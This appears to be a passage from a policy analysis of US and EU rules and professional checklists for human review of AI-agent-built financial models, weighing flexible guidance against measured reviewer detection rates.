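The new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the regulators say they won't criticise a bank for departing from it. The FDIC's summary, *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), says only that a departure "alone" will not bring criticism. Under a footnote to the guidance, regulators can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice, which brings the guidance closer to the FDIC's wording.

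### A workbook built by an AI agent

The regulators left out generative AI and AI agents because both are new and changing quickly. They don't discuss whether that exclusion applies to an ordinary spreadsheet built by an agent, and it probably depends on what the spreadsheet does.

Suppose a bank's AI agent builds a ten-year company valuation in a workbook. The guidance excludes the agent itself. But the workbook's formulas apply financial theory to discount future cash flows and estimate a terminal value, so a complex enough workbook seems to count as a model no matter who wrote the formulas. A bank could argue instead that the exclusion covers everything the agent produces.

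A departmental budget that adds up salaries and rent would probably fall outside the guidance because it is simple arithmetic, even if a person built it. If the agent calculates a valuation in its own code and reports only the answer, the bank has no separate workbook to treat as a model.

Errors can compound even in simple arithmetic, but a budget with 300 simple formulas might get no validation while the valuation next to it gets a full one.

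When the guidance excludes an AI tool, a bank is still supposed to use its general risk management to decide which controls the tool needs. Sullivan & Cromwell stress that the exclusion doesn't exempt AI from this. A bank that lends $50 million based on an unchecked AI valuation could still face action for an unsafe practice, but the guidance doesn't specify how much checking would have been enough.

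According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the regulators planned to issue a public request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, particularly generative AI and agents. They had apparently not issued it by early December 2026, more than seven months later.

### What bank examiners ask

Bank examiners have started asking about AI. In June, Quartz (2026) cited a Reuters report that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were raising AI in every routine examination. Their questions included how a bank organises human review. The regulators were mainly gathering facts and had not prescribed particular practices.

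State regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, followed in September. Their umbrella group published questions, lists of documents and risk levels that examiners may use, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

The OCC issued its own framework for examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), on 4 November. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for artificial intelligence, so the framework covers ordinary AI systems as well as very advanced ones. It applies mainly to generative AI and agents, which the April guidance left out.

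The OCC's framework distinguishes a human "in the loop", who reviews and approves the output before the bank uses it, from a human "on the loop", who monitors the system and can step in. Someone who signs off a valuation before a loan is in the loop, while someone who watches a dashboard of automatic payments is on it. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists factors that may determine how closely people are involved, including the consequences of an error and how easily the bank can reverse it.

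OCC (2026) advises examiners to judge risk by consequences instead of technical sophistication. In its example, a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts. A bank could misapply this to financial models by treating an agent that builds a workbook as low risk because it only produces a draft, even though a number in that draft may decide whether the bank makes a loan. The framework's other factors, including the financial impact of a decision, would place such an agent at a higher risk level.

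The framework comes closest of all these texts to addressing whether reviewers find errors. One of its six main parts, Assurance, concerns evidence that a bank's controls over AI keep working, and human review is one of those controls. An examiner could therefore reasonably ask a bank how it knows its reviewers catch mistakes. But the framework creates no enforceable requirements, and a bank could try to answer with a log of completed reviews.

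The OCC used AI to help with the framework itself, and according to a footnote, a person "reviewed, edited, and approved" the content. Readers can't tell from this how thorough the review was or whether the reviewer corrected anything.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding law, with fines for companies that break it. Article 14 requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which the Act defines by how they are used. Most of the duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must supply the system in a form that lets people oversee it effectively.

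The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires that overseers be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to stop the system. Finally, they must be able to "remain aware" that they may rely on the output too much (automation bias), especially when the system provides information or recommendations for a person's decision.

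Awareness alone is a weak safeguard. Virk and Liu's participants missed serious flaws even though every task carried a warning, and a provider could meet much of the awareness duty with a similar on-screen warning.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the duty is also hard to enforce. It criticises the Act for focusing on providers, because design and working conditions also cause automation bias. For example, a lender that gives each reviewer 200 applications a day pressures them to accept the AI's answers, whatever the software company wrote in its manual.

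Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces. With narrow exceptions, nobody may act on a match until two people have verified it separately, so either can block a false match. But even this rule doesn't specify how many false matches the reviewers have to catch.

Few of a finance department's calculations fall under Article 14. The financial uses the Act treats as high-risk are assessing individuals' creditworthiness (except to detect fraud) and assessing risks and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. A company valuation, a sales forecast or a loan to a business would normally fall outside the article.

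The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. A lender should confirm which date is in force before relying on the delay.

### Standards and checklists for analysts

The Treasury first published the Aqua Book, the UK government's standard for analytical work, in 2015 after the failed West Coast rail competition. The book separates verification, which means checking whether a model calculates what its designers intended, from validation, which means checking whether the model suits its purpose. The rail model might have passed verification but would have failed validation, because officials needed cash amounts.

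The Aqua Book calls for more checking when more is at stake, from the builder's own tests up to an external audit. That gives departments a reason to plan and record their checks, but nobody can tell from a completed checklist how many errors the checkers missed.

Accountants have more specific advice on AI. ICAEW's *How to identify AI errors in financial models* (June 2026) draws on Ian Schnoor of the Financial Modeling Institute, which accredits modellers, and gives a 13-item checklist for reviewing AI-built models. It advises reviewers to look for hidden sheets, hardcoded numbers, formulas that change partway along a row, and balance sheets forced to balance. It also advises them to test whether the model's internal checks work in every period, because some AI agents' checks don't.

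Schnoor advises against trusting the AI's answers about its own work. He has asked an AI whether a workbook contained links to other files and got the wrong answer, and the AI agreed with him once he pointed out the links. Reviewers can ask the AI such questions, but they have to confirm the answers by hand.

The checklist is most useful for faults that are visible in the workbook. A few items go further, such as checking whether a company could manufacture everything it is forecast to sell. Another is to check that short-term debt covers cash shortfalls, which might lead reviewers to the unused credit line that one agent in Poeltl's tests overlooked. But the checklist doesn't include comparing the model with the client's instructions, although misreading them was the most common fault in those tests. It also doesn't include tracing inputs to their sources, so the valuation with the wrong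 inflation figure could pass all 13 checks.

ICAEW also suggests asking the AI the same question in different words and comparing the answers. This can expose a random slip, but not a choice that the AI makes every time.

A second list comes from Ghani, an accounting manager at the telecoms company Ooredoo Qatar, who wrote in August 2026 for the magazine of the accountancy body ACCA. It is one author's opinion and not an official standard. He argues that companies designed their reviews to catch human errors and need stricter ones for AI. His minimum review covers six points:

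- standard libraries of prompts
- approved AI tools
- labels that separate AI-generated from human-written material
- performance measures and confidence levels
- checks of inputs and sources by hand
- an analytical review, which tests whether the figures make sense together

The last two points are the most likely to uncover a wrong number. Ghani's example is a report by EY Canada that put the market for loyalty points at over $200 billion, with 30% to 50% of the points unused. The unused points would then be worth $60 billion to $100 billion, but later pages put them at over $200 billion. A reader who compared the two passages would have seen the conflict. The first four points mostly help a company show that staff followed a procedure, and staff can do that and still approve a false figure.

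### Flexible rules or measured performance

Regulators have good reasons to leave the details to companies. A practice that suits a large bank may be wasteful for a small one, and the same model can pose different risks depending on who uses it. Detailed rules also go out of date quickly. Schnoor says AI modelling tools were "lousy" until February 2026, when they became able to build strong models. A rule written in 2025 might have focused on broken formulas, which are no longer the main fault of the best agents.

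A required detection rate would also be easy to manipulate. A manager who wants a good score can plant errors that reviewers will find, such as misspelt labels and obvious sign errors, and leave out the doubtful assumptions they would miss. Reviewers might then learn to look for planted errors and neglect everything else.

Measuring takes a lot of data as well. If d is the detection rate and m is the margin of error a company will accept, the number of planted errors it needs is about:

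1.96² × d(1 − d) ÷ m²

Estimating a detection rate of 63% to within ten percentage points either way takes about 90 planted errors. A company that builds a dozen valuations a year could plant eight in each, but it would need most of a year to reach 90 and would learn only the average for all its reviewers. It would need more planted errors if some workbooks are much harder to check than others. A large bank could collect the same data in weeks, and a professional body could pool results from smaller firms.

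Flexible rules work well only if a company can tell whether its approach is good enough. A record of completed reviews shows little about that, which is the case for measuring how many errors reviewers find. A reviewer who finds a third of the errors would sign the same form as one who finds two thirds, and an examiner who saw only the forms couldn't tell them apart.

In the April guidance, the regulators removed a detailed framework without replacing it for AI agents. An article in American Banker objects that this leaves bankers to solve many of the problems themselves. It also cites a finding that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, and that standard insurance policies leave significant gaps. Lawsuits may push companies to check more carefully, but usually only after an error has cost somebody money.

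A regulator could combine the two approaches by requiring evidence that review works and letting each company choose how to produce it. A large bank might plant errors, while a small firm might have a second person recheck a sample of approved workbooks and count the errors the first reviewer missed. The OCC's examiners could already ask for this evidence under the Assurance part of their framework, although a bank would be free to answer that it has none.
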